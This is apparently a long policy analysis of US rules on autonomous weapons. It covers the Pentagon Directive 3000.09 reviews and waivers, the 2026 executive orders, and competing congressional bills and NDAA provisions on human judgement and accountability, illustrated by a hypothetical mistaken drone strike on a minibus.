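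### Who signs the reviews

Most autonomous weapons need unanimous approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. Two officials take part in both reviews: the under secretary for policy, who is a civilian, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer.

| Stage | Who must approve | Main points they must verify |
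|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The design allows appropriate human judgement, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets. Test plans and a preliminary legal review exist. |
| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Testing has covered realistic conditions, and the weapon, its controls and the training have shown that people can exercise appropriate judgement. Engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. A full legal review is complete. |

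For a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, a standard decision point in Pentagon purchasing. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. A working group of policy, purchasing, testing, legal, AI and Joint Staff representatives supports the reviewers and advises the services on whether a weapon needs a review.

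An approval covers a type of weapon, but the weapon needs both reviews again if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. A weapon might need fresh approval if engineers retrained its vision model to recognise a new class of vehicle, depending on how large the change was. In the fielding review, officials must also confirm that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the weapon's use that could cause failures.

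Semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive systems are exempt from the senior reviews. The exemption depends on how the department intends to use the weapon, and purchasing rules must require officials to document that intention. A combatant commander who later wants to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption must first get the senior approvals.

The policy comes closest to defining "appropriate" in its reviews. For each weapon reviewed, officials must decide whether the controls, training and planned use leave people enough room to exercise judgment. Outsiders cannot check how strictly officials apply this test. In October 2023 the Pentagon declined to comment on whether any particular weapon had been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

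### Waivers, and what Congress learns of them

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can request a waiver. In principle, a reviewer who expects a colleague to refuse could ask the deputy secretary to bypass the review. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last.

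A waiver removes only the approvals. The design standard, the testing rules, the services' own legal reviews and the duty of care still apply because they appear in other parts of the directive. But three senior officials no longer have to confirm, before the weapon reaches the troops, that anyone has met those requirements.

Congress added a reporting rule in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The defense secretary must notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of issuing any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. The rule also covers "any successor directive", so it would still apply if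 the department replaced Directive 3000.09. Congress placed the rule in the permanent code of federal law, so it does not lapse with the fiscal year (PolicyRisk, *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance*, 2026).

The committees may learn of a waiver too late to affect the weapon's first use. At the pace of the strikes on Iran, most of a campaign could take place during a month's delay. The provision gives the committees no power to block a waiver and does not require the notice to identify the commanders who will use the weapon. It does give Congress a written reason for the waiver, which Congress can later compare with what happened.

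Congress also receives information under two older requirements. The fiscal 2024 act requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the fiscal 2026 act extended that report to cover legal reviews. If a future version of the directive abolished the senior reviews, there would be no waivers to report, but the secretary would still have to explain the change.

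### Why the Pentagon will not fix a level of judgement

The government defended the flexible wording in an August 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service. It argued that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. It said the right level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the setting, and even between functions of the same weapon.

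A single fixed level of human involvement would be too strict for some situations or too loose for others. A warship under attack by a dozen missiles could be sunk if a rule required an officer to approve each interception, and there may be no civilians nearby for the rule to protect. The same rule makes much more sense for a drone hunting vehicles in a town. Technology also changes faster than policy. Horowitz told NOTUS that his team had drafted the 2023 version to adapt to new technologies, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that a new policy could be out of date within six months.

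Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that the directive leaves unclear what level of human judgment is appropriate and who decides. The group also objects to the waivers and the lack of openness about reviews, and it notes that the 2023 version says weapons "will" meet the standard where the 2012 version said "shall". The change of verb probably matters little, since the directive still assigns the work to particular offices. The complaint about clarity is stronger. The warship example shows that the level must vary, but the department could still set and publish a level for each class of weapon. For example, it might require an operator to confirm every target in a populated area while letting ships defend themselves automatically. Some details would have to stay secret because an enemy could exploit them, but that hardly justifies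 having no public minimum for any weapon.

The department could easily undo even a precise standard in a directive, because it can change its own policy without a vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could write the directive's requirements into law if it wanted more oversight.

### What the 2020 AI principles add

The directive also applies five ethical principles to AI in weapons. The defense secretary adopted them in February 2020, and they require the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Their wording covers the department's AI capabilities in general, so they would seem to apply to a targeting decision-support system such as Maven, which the directive's own rules do not cover because it is not a weapon.

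Under the "responsible" principle, the department's personnel must use appropriate judgement and care while remaining responsible for "the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities". The principle also covers people who take no part in a strike, such as a programme manager who accepts a poorly tested model. It does not mention contractors, who build much of the software.

The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was made, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation". An investigator could use this documentation to check whether the training images included buses. But the principle does not expressly require a log of each strike, so the investigator might still not know what the operator saw on the screen or how long they looked at it.

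The directive gives the principles some practical force by requiring officials to draw up "concrete, testable requirements" for them and the senior reviewers to check that a weapon's AI is consistent with them. It provides no comparable check for software that is not part of a weapon.

### New orders in 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum to speed up the use of AI, with the goal of "becoming an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", NOTUS reported. On 9 January he also ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under such contracts, the main limits on how forces use a model are the law and the department's policy. The law of armed conflict sets no level of human judgement for a strike, so much depends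 on what the directive requires.

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, and required a review every year after that. The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

The memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which overlaps with the 2020 principle that AI should be governable. It has no counterpart to the 2020 principle that AI should be traceable, although it requires testing and verification. The memorandum neither mentions nor repeals the 2020 principles, but it requires the department to align all relevant policies with its terms.

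It also contains a passage on accountability, under which commanders at every level remain "responsible and accountable." The obligations in that passage concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. They do not include an officer's duty regarding foreign civilians killed by a drone.

A week after the president's order, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, warned Hegseth in a letter that a rushed update could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians (Gallego, 2026). Enemies might trick hastily fielded weapons into such attacks so that host countries would expel US forces. Horowitz was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid weapons that might kill their own troops. Their incentive to prevent errors that kill only foreign civilians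 is probably weaker, so preventing those errors depends more on formal safeguards.

Gallego also asked which civilian-harm staff were working on the risks of autonomous weapons and targeting software, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon unit for such weapons, had its own civilian-harm staff. The 2023 directive does not guarantee these specialists a role. It requires reviewers to consider risks to non-targets, but the working group that supports the reviewers does not include an office dedicated to civilian harm.

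Analysts wanted the update to settle which systems the rules cover. In July, while the update was still pending, an article in Just Security argued for tighter definitions, partly because some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are classed as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. CSIS proposed treating a software-driven kill chain as itself a weapon system. Under that definition, software such as Maven could need the senior approvals that now apply to drones.

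The department also plans to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together under a four-star headquarters that would begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". If the headquarters buys and develops its own weapons, it would need duties like those the 2023 directive places on the armed services, including testing the weapons and certifying their operators.

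## Whom would the bills in Congress hold accountable?

Directive 3000.09 assigns duties to many of the people involved in a strike but does not specify which of them is accountable for the result. Three bills in Congress would put human responsibility into federal law, which the Pentagon cannot rewrite on its own, but they differ on who should bear it. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June 2026. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in the House on 16 July. It has one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. Each bill went to the armed services committee of its chamber.

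The differences are easiest to see in a strike where nobody means to harm civilians. Targeting software misidentifies a minibus on drone video as an enemy ammunition truck. An analyst watches the clip and passes the vehicle on as a target. A battalion commander, typically a lieutenant colonel in charge of several hundred soldiers, approves the attack under authority delegated by a general. An operator then launches a loitering munition, a small drone that circles before diving into its target. The munition's onboard AI follows the vehicle the commander approved, and nine civilians die in the strike.

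### The highest-ranking officer

The HALO Act requires the defense secretary to identify a "designated commander" as accountable "for each engagement or class of engagements", however much AI contributed to the choice of target. The secretary would have to identify a commander accountable for the attack on the minibus even though software found the vehicle. The rule applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend, rank or engage targets. The munition is semi-autonomous because a person selected the vehicle, and the act covers it because it has its own AI. The act might not have applied if the only AI had been in the separate targeting software.

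The HALO Act defines the designated commander as the "highest ranking commissioned officer within the chain of command" who has "operational or administrative command authority" over the weapon system. The battalion commander has operational authority over the munition, but so do the brigade and division commanders above and the four-star officer who runs operations across the region. Read literally, the definition makes the four-star officer the designated commander. That officer would also fill the role for every other covered strike in the region, so it is odd that the act calls for a designation by engagement or class.

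The word "administrative" complicates this further, because American units belong to a second chain of command, which runs through the armed services and handles matters such as training, supply and discipline. The highest officer in that chain may be a different person.

The definition also leaves out civilians, including the defense secretary and the president. If a strike carries so much risk to civilians that the secretary or the president has to approve it, the act would still make an officer accountable for that decision.

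The designated commander "shall exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force, and designers must build the weapons to require this. A weapon must also require the designated commander's independent review before it attacks previously unauthorised targets or operates in a materially larger area. A four-star officer could not do this personally for each strike. At the rate of 2,000 targets in 96 hours, as in the war with Iran, one officer would have less than three minutes per target, even if the officer never slept.

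The phrase "class of engagements" would let the four-star officer approve a class such as attacks on ammunition trucks in one border district, set its limits and leave the individual strikes to the battalion commander. The act does not define a class or limit its size or duration. A general who approved such a class would be accountable for the attack on the minibus without having heard of the vehicle beforehand. The general's power to narrow or cancel the class could still be called ultimate control, but generals already have that power over the units they command.

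Other parts of the act fit the battalion commander better. The secretary must issue rules under which the chain of command for these weapons mirrors the one for ordinary operations. In an ordinary strike under delegated authority, the battalion commander decides. *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026), a press release from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, describes a commander who "maintains ultimate discretion over the use of force" without mentioning rank. The drafters may have meant the officer who actually makes the decision but written a definition that applies to someone several levels higher. Congress could fix the definition by naming the most senior person who approved the strike or, for a class of strikes, who set the limits.

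### The people who authorise, supervise and terminate

Beyer's House bill makes any use of force with an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system" subject to human command responsibility, but it does not define "human command responsibility." It requires the secretary to set up procedures that identify each commander or operator "responsible for authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the force.

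After the minibus strike, the procedures would have to identify the battalion commander, who authorised the attack, and the operator, who watched the munition and could perhaps have called it off. The general is a harder case because delegating authority might count as authorising the attack. The analyst is neither a commander nor an operator, so the bill probably does not cover the analyst, or the engineers who trained the software, or whoever decided that its error rate was good enough. The bill does not specify whether the names must be on file before the attack or whether anyone outside the Pentagon would learn them.

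A second procedure requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for each decision to use these systems with the intention of killing. Any one of the three is enough. Beyer said the legislation would ensure that a human decision-maker "always remains in the loop", according to the Office of Congressman Tom Barrett's *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (2026). Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes the legislation as intended to ensure that humans make the final decision on lethal force.

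The text is less strict than either description. It concerns the decision to use the system, which a commander makes by sending an autonomous drone over a valley for two hours. "Oversight" does not clearly require anyone to approve what the drone then attacks. Barrett, the Republican cosponsor, had earlier proposed a stricter amendment to the annual defence bill, which would have prohibited using AI to carry out offensive lethal force independently. The amendment never reached the House floor.

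### Checking the target against a second source

For five years after enactment, the strictest part of Beyer's bill would require a commander or operator to verify any target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". The check presumably has to come before the attack, although the bill does not state this.

The battalion commander might have compared the software's label with intercepted radio traffic or asked a soldier near the road what was driving past, and either check could have revealed the minibus. But the wording would probably also let the commander check the label against the same drone video that the software had analysed, because a camera recorded the video and no AI generated it. If glare on the roof led the software to label the minibus a truck, a tired officer might well make the same mistake. Even a ten-year-old database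 entry would qualify if a person had typed it in.

How much the check achieves therefore depends on how independent the second source is, but the bill accepts even a source that shares the software's weaknesses. Suppose the software is wrong about one vehicle in 500. A second source that catches nine errors in ten would reduce the rate to one in 5,000, while one that shares the software's weaknesses and catches only one error in ten would leave it at about one in 556.

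The check is also hard to apply to autonomous weapons. When a commander sends a drone to look for rocket launchers, nobody yet knows which objects it will attack, so nobody can verify them. Either the drone has to wait for approval before each attack, which would make it semi-autonomous in practice, or "any target" has to mean the type of target and the area. On the first reading, the bill would nearly ban offensive autonomous weapons for five years, which is much stricter than its loose language on oversight.

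The bill gives no reason for the five-year limit. The sponsors may expect AI to become reliable enough by then to make the check unnecessary, but the check would lapse even if it didn't. The only evidence the bill requires is a report after one year on how far the new rules have "prevented or delayed" the use of force. The secretary would not have to estimate how many of the prevented strikes would have been mistakes. If a second source had saved the minibus, the report could count that strike as prevented without saying it would have been a mistake.

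### An ability to understand and intervene

Kelly's bill does not specify who is accountable for a strike. It defines its central term, "ultimate human responsibility", as the *ability* of a commander or operator to exercise informed human agency. They must be able to understand the weapon's operational context, "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a comparison of the Senate bills, finds that none of them defines meaningful human control comprehensively and that Kelly's comes closest.

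An investigator of the minibus strike could use the definition to judge the equipment, asking whether the screen showed the operator enough about the software's reasoning and whether the munition had a working way to abort. The bill covers AI capabilities as well as weapons, so the investigator could also examine the software that flagged the vehicle. The bill also requires regular tests of operators' skill at identifying targets by hand, which might have helped an operator recognise the minibus.

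But people can have an ability without using it. If the operator had twenty seconds and an abort button and did nothing, the Pentagon could still have met the standard, and Kelly's bill would not identify who should have pressed the button.

The requirements in Kelly's bill also depend on the weapon's design. The bill requires its design features only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several of them, including the means to intervene, only "when appropriate given system design". If a manufacturer builds a munition with no data link after launch, the Pentagon could argue that a way to intervene is not appropriate to that design. *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, quotes Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who introduced similar legislation in the House, as saying that the bill ensures an operator "can always oversee,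 override, or shut down an autonomous weapon". The word "always" is hard to reconcile with the Senate text.

| | HALO Act (Schiff) | Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (Beyer) | Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it names | The highest-ranking commissioned officer with command authority over the weapon | Each commander or operator who authorises, supervises and terminates the force | Nobody |
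| What it requires of people | The designated commander exercises ultimate discretion, judgment and control | A person oversees, approves or is in the loop; for five years, someone checks the target against a second source | Commanders and operators are able to understand the weapon, supervise or stop it, and keep its use lawful |
| The minibus | Literally, the four-star regional commander | The battalion commander and the operator | No one; the question is whether the equipment and training gave people enough control |

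### What happens to the person named

None of the three bills creates an offence, sets a penalty for an individual or gives victims' families a right to sue. The HALO Act makes its designated commander accountable "under applicable military and international laws", so the existing rules and their gaps would still apply. Under those rules, the honest belief that the minibus was an ammunition truck would probably protect both the four-star officer and the battalion commander from a war crimes conviction.

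The bills could still make a charge of dereliction of duty easier to bring. A prosecutor today has to rely on vague duties such as "appropriate care". If the Pentagon issued a procedure under Beyer's bill that required a second source, and the battalion commander did not get one, the prosecutor could point to that specific failure. This may be the most practical legal effect of any of the naming rules, and it comes more from the duty given to the named person than from naming them. The HALO Act's duty to exercise "ultimate discretion" is harder to enforce, because a general who set broad limits months earlier can claim to have exercised it.

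The firmest sanctions in two of the bills apply to weapons. The HALO Act would take effect 180 days after enactment. Within another 180 days, the secretary would have to review every covered system in use and immediately stop using any whose compliance the secretary could not attest to. The same clause would also require the secretary to send Congress any justification for "continued use" of such a system while the department fixes it, which is hard to reconcile with the order to stop.

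Kelly's bill would bar certain autonomous weapons from the field until the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation certified them. The director is the closest the bill comes to naming a responsible person, but the director would certify the weapon, not any particular strike. The requirement would not have covered the munition that hit the minibus, since it applies only to weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. The director's office might also struggle to do the work, because the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

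### The sponsors' case

Beyer mainly argues that people must make the decisions because machines cannot "be held accountable for mistakes, war crimes, or catastrophic escalation". Kelly's office warned that the lack of clear requirements for human judgement and accountability creates legal, ethical and operational risks. Schiff said that the military cannot depend on technology alone when mistakes can be fatal. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic cosponsor of Beyer's bill, listed friendly fire and unintended escalation alongside civilian deaths, so the argument is not only about protecting foreign civilians.

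Naveed Shah, an Iraq veteran and political director of the veterans' group Common Defense, said that Beyer's bill "restores accountability to war-making" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

Beyer's premise is true, but it does not show that naming a person would prevent mistakes. Naming would prevent them only if officers checked targets more carefully, or refused more often, because their names were attached to the strike. This is plausible, since people generally take more care over what they sign, but the sponsors' statements cite no evidence for it. Even if officers behaved no differently, investigators would not have to spend months working out who approved the attack.

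### Objections and replies

Critics worry most about delay. The retired general Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton, who heads a defence technology company, discuss Beyer's bill in *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). They argue that rigidly requiring approval in real time could lead to American deaths and even increase civilian deaths. They picture an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to confirm the software's decision. They write that the operator's click may reassure the public but may also become a ritual.

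Their evidence on accuracy is at most suggestive. They quote another retired general, John Murray, who recalled that the army could consider a young soldier ready to be a tank gunner after he correctly sorted friend from foe on 80 per cent of flash cards. Experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 per cent on recognition tasks. This compares a minimum standard for novices with the results of experimental software, and the two may not have been tested on the same pictures. In early tests of Maven, according to Just Security, the software correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and fell to 30 per cent in snow. Maven has been developed for years since, so those figures are a poor guide to its accuracy now, but they show how much such comparisons depend on test conditions.

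Beyer's concern would remain even with a very accurate machine, because it would still sometimes hit a minibus and somebody would have to answer for it. Wesley and Poynton agree that commanders must remain legally accountable. They want the law to cover the whole chain of decisions. Commanders would approve the mission and the type of target, limit the area and time, set the level of confidence at which the weapon may attack, and keep the power to stop it. Direct human review would be strictest in populated areas and where the targets are people.

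Much of this is compatible with the bills. The two men partly concede this when they note that Beyer's wording leaves room for judgement at different points. Recording a name would not delay a strike if staff did it in advance. The delay would come from the second-source check and the HALO Act's review of new targets. Those steps are also the most likely to have saved the minibus, because a commander who had only approved "ammunition trucks" in advance would have had no reason to look at it.

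Another objection is that naming a commander produces a scapegoat. In an officer's account published by The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, a commander receives a recommendation from an allied country's AI model, with a stated confidence of 0.94. Allied analysts whom the commander has never met have spent sixteen hours on the target. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander must answer for a recommendation that they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit".

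It would be unfair to blame that commander for a hidden flaw in the model. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions drive the outcome. None of the three bills names a developer or the official who accepted the software.

A commander can be accountable without being guilty. Commanders already answer for shells and aircraft they did not build, and military law is supposed to judge them on what they knew and could do. A legal duty to exercise judgement also gives a commander a better reason to refuse a strike when ninety seconds is not enough to judge it. The Cove's article proposes practical protections, including a second officer's approval for riskier strikes. It also suggests a script in which the legal officer asks whether the target is lawful on evidence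 "independent of the AI", a stricter test than Beyer's, which accepts data that AI has partly generated.

The risk of scapegoating also depends on whom the law names. Beyer's bill would identify the battalion commander and the operator, but perhaps not the general whose demand for more strikes left them so little time. The HALO Act's literal definition is better here because blame could not stop with a lieutenant colonel. But a four-star officer can truthfully say he or she never saw the minibus, and if investigators accept that as an excuse, the designation achieves little. A better rule would name both the person who approved the strike and the person who set its pace and limits, and would specify each one's duties.

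The last objection, that the Pentagon already has a policy, applies to much of Kelly's bill, which his office says "codifies and builds upon" the directive. The HALO Act also copies much of the directive, including the reviews by senior officials. But the naming rules in Schiff's and Beyer's bills have no counterpart in the directive, and Beyer's bill expressly leaves the directive in place.

Writing existing policy into law can still be worthwhile. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise a directive without Congress. The secretary must now notify Congress of waivers and changes, so "quietly" is an overstatement, but Congress has no vote on either. The HALO Act would guard against gradual weakening of the department's AI principles by tying weapons to those principles as they stood on 1 January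 2025.

If the HALO Act became law with its present definition of a designated commander, the Pentagon could not correct that definition by reissuing a directive. Congress would have to pass another act to move the responsibility from the four-star officer to the person who approved the strike.

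## What has the annual US defence act taken up?

Congress can write parts of the bills from Schiff, Beyer and Kelly into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law it passes every year, instead of passing each bill separately. Schiff and Kelly introduced their bills just before the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. The committee used much of the proposed material, but its main provision does not name a commander who is accountable for a strike.

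### From two bills to a negotiated text

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill on 5 June and the Senate committee finished its own on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association. The full House passed its bill on 22 July. Negotiators worked from the House bill and the Senate committee's version, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the agreed text on 8 December.

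The result is a new House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Its early sections include operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels and a plan for reconnaissance units built around drones. Myers (2026) reports in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* that the bill was still a draft on 9 December and tried to rein in Defense Secretary Hegseth. A negotiated bill needs votes in both chambers and the president's signature. The negotiators could keep, change or drop either chamber's rules on AI, so the provisions each side brought to the talks, described below, may differ from the final law.

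### What the Senate committee wrote

The committee's main provision is section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). It applies to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI that supports certain steps of a lethal attack, such as validating a target or deciding to engage it. The section would set a Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable" while providing "appropriate human oversight".

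Section 1647 does not rank the two aims. They are compatible when a ship's automatic defences stop missiles that no crew could stop by hand, but they conflict when oversight takes time. In the minibus strike, a call to a soldier near the road might have saved nine people, but a unit that made such a call for every target would attack fewer targets in a day.

The committee's text goes further than Directive 3000.09 in one respect. The directive's main standard concerns what a weapon's design allows people to do, while the committee's text would have the defense secretary ensure that personnel actually "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI. A commander who launched a weapon without reading the test reports would fall short of that, however good the weapon's controls were. It is less clear how anyone could consistently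 monitor a drone after an enemy had jammed its data link.

That duty is one of five that closely follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles. The committee replaced the equity principle with a duty to ensure accuracy. It replaced traceability with a duty to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and left out the requirement for auditable methods and data sources, although a separate clause covers records.

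Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", the standard from Kelly's bill. The committee's definition describes the ability to stop a weapon as "guaranteeing human responsibility", but keeps the exception for weapons whose design does not allow intervention.

The committee also tried to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific by creating two levels. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. The level determines how fully twelve testing requirements apply, but the section does not specify how much more human judgement a Level 2 weapon needs. It therefore does not provide the published scale that the directive lacks, although Just Security describes the levels as risk tiers with corresponding levels of required human judgement.

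For software, an AI capability reaches Level 2 if it uses certain legally protected personal data, or if its failure would severely affect the mission it was designed for. Oddly, deaths are not a criterion. The software that mistook the minibus for an ammunition truck would probably still reach Level 2, because such a failure severely affects a targeting tool's mission, but the nine civilian deaths would not count towards its level.

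The strongest wording is in a list of prohibitions, which would bar the secretary from using autonomy or AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to carry out certain surveillance of people in the United States, or to let an autonomous weapon use lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Law's headline called this a proposed ban on "AI killer robots". It would ban some uses, but a commander who picked a valley, set a two-hour limit and sent an autonomous drone to hunt rocket launchers could argue that those choices involved appropriate judgement, and the Pentagon would be the first to decide whether they did.

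### Fewer signatures, and no named commander

The committee's text, which the Arms Control Association describes as codifying the directive's review process, has very similar criteria but looser approval requirements. Under the directive, three senior officials must agree before development and three before fielding. Section 1647 requires verification by the under secretary for research and engineering, or someone else the defense secretary designates, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The under secretary for policy has no required role. The Pentagon could keep the extra approvals as its own policy, but this law would not require them.

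In other ways the reviews would be stricter. They would cover AI used in lethal targeting even when it is not part of a weapon, and each verification would expire after three years. Unlike the directive, the section has no waiver for urgent military need. However, its closing clause provides that nothing in the section prevents "rapid development and deployment" of AI-based capabilities in a crisis, conflict or war. The clause also describes the section as "temporary in nature" until the technology needs less oversight, but gives no end date.

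All these officials would be accountable for approving a type of weapon or software. For the strike itself, section 1647 refers only to "commanders and operators" in general. After the attack on the minibus, an investigator could ask whether the battalion commander and the operator had been able to understand and stop the munition, but the section would not establish which of them was accountable.

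Section 1653 comes closer. According to Just Security's summary, it directs the secretary to issue regulations that keep the use of force subject to a clear, accountable human chain of command and prevent any weapon from eliminating human responsibility. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Zaza Tsotniashvili, the Tbilisi professor, thought Congress was responding to a fear that autonomous systems would kill civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". The committee left most of the work on that point to the Pentagon, whose regulations could require a name for each strike or, less usefully, restate that the chain of command is responsible, as the Pentagon already does.

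### Whose proposals the committee used

The committee relied most on the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, which the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June, two days before the committee finished. The committee's Republican majority accepted its language into the base text of the defence bill, probably in large part because Reed is the committee's senior Democrat.

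Coons and Reed concentrated on testing and certification, and the idea of sorting systems by the human judgement they need comes from their bill. The bill would have exempted weapons that the secretary found "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, provided that people supervised the weapons continuously and Congress, once notified, did not object. The committee's list of exceptions omits this exemption. It was risky in some ways, but it would at least have made the Pentagon compare a weapon's safety with that of the alternatives.

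The committee took the definition of ultimate human responsibility from Kelly's bill, along with other substantial parts, such as regular tests of operators' skill at identifying targets by hand. A separate section adopts a proposal by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton for a study of whether troops lose essential skills as they rely on AI. Kelly's bill would also have kept some weapons out of the field until the Pentagon's testing director certified them. The committee's less strict version, section 1647, requires the director to ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions, but no clause expressly requires the director's approval before a weapon is fielded.

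The prohibitions match those in the AI Guardrails Act, from Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat. Her bill consisted almost entirely of the three bans. It also let the secretary waive one of them, the ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgement and supervision, but only in "extraordinary circumstances" and if the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators.

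Just Security considers the committee's ban stronger because the committee removed the waiver. The ban does allow fewer exceptions, but the committee also removed the comparison with human operators. Section 1647 therefore does not require anyone to assess whether a drone that wrongly attacks one vehicle in 500 is better or worse than the crew it replaces. The committee's ban also omits the word "supervision".

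One critic of Slotkin's bill had already told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" undefined was a "loophole" likely to make the bill meaningless. Klare was more favourable and thought the exceptions very strict, but conceded that a determined Pentagon would find a way around Congress. The objection to "appropriate" applies equally to the committee's version, since the two levels do not define it either.

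Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had offered the committee a way to identify who is accountable for military uses of AI. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which she introduced on 2 June, covers "high-consequence" uses, including software that recommends targets for lethal operations. For each such use, the Pentagon would need "a clearly identified accountable human decision-maker or accountable chain of decision-makers". These people would need training, the practical ability to stop the system and a procedure for referring doubtful results to someone else for review. Where technically feasible, they would also need enough information to understand the system's important outputs.

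Gillibrand's proposal would also have required the secretary to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before the Pentagon first used a category of high-consequence AI in operations, and to identify the accountable decision-makers and operators. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice could come up to 48 hours after first use. Congress would therefore have had names for the software behind the minibus strike, but they might have been the wrong ones, because the notice concerns the first deployment of a whole category and officers change posts. The battalion commander who approved the attack two years later might never have appeared on the list.

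The committee did not adopt that notice or Gillibrand's near-ban on autonomous weapons, which would have allowed them mainly for local defence against attacks by missiles and other military objects. Her bill also barred AI from selecting targets for nuclear weapons, while the committee barred it only from the decision to launch or detonate them.

Section 1647 also leaves out Schiff's designated commander, but it does include a central repository for incidents, as does the HALO Act. Units would have to report cases where a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. They would therefore have had to report the minibus error even if the analyst had caught it in time. The committee wanted the repository to follow the model of aviation safety reporting, which generally encourages people to report errors by protecting them from punishment. That is a sensible way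 to improve software, but it is not meant to establish who is responsible for a death.

### The House version

The House was more willing to leave the rules to the Pentagon. Section 1524 of its bill, proposed by Representative Sara Jacobs, would require an update to Directive 3000.09. The new policy would have to cover human responsibility, human intervention, auditability, testing and training, and sort AI systems into categories with different limits. But the House set no standard for any of these. President Trump had already ordered an update, so the section would mainly give the Pentagon a list of subjects to cover.

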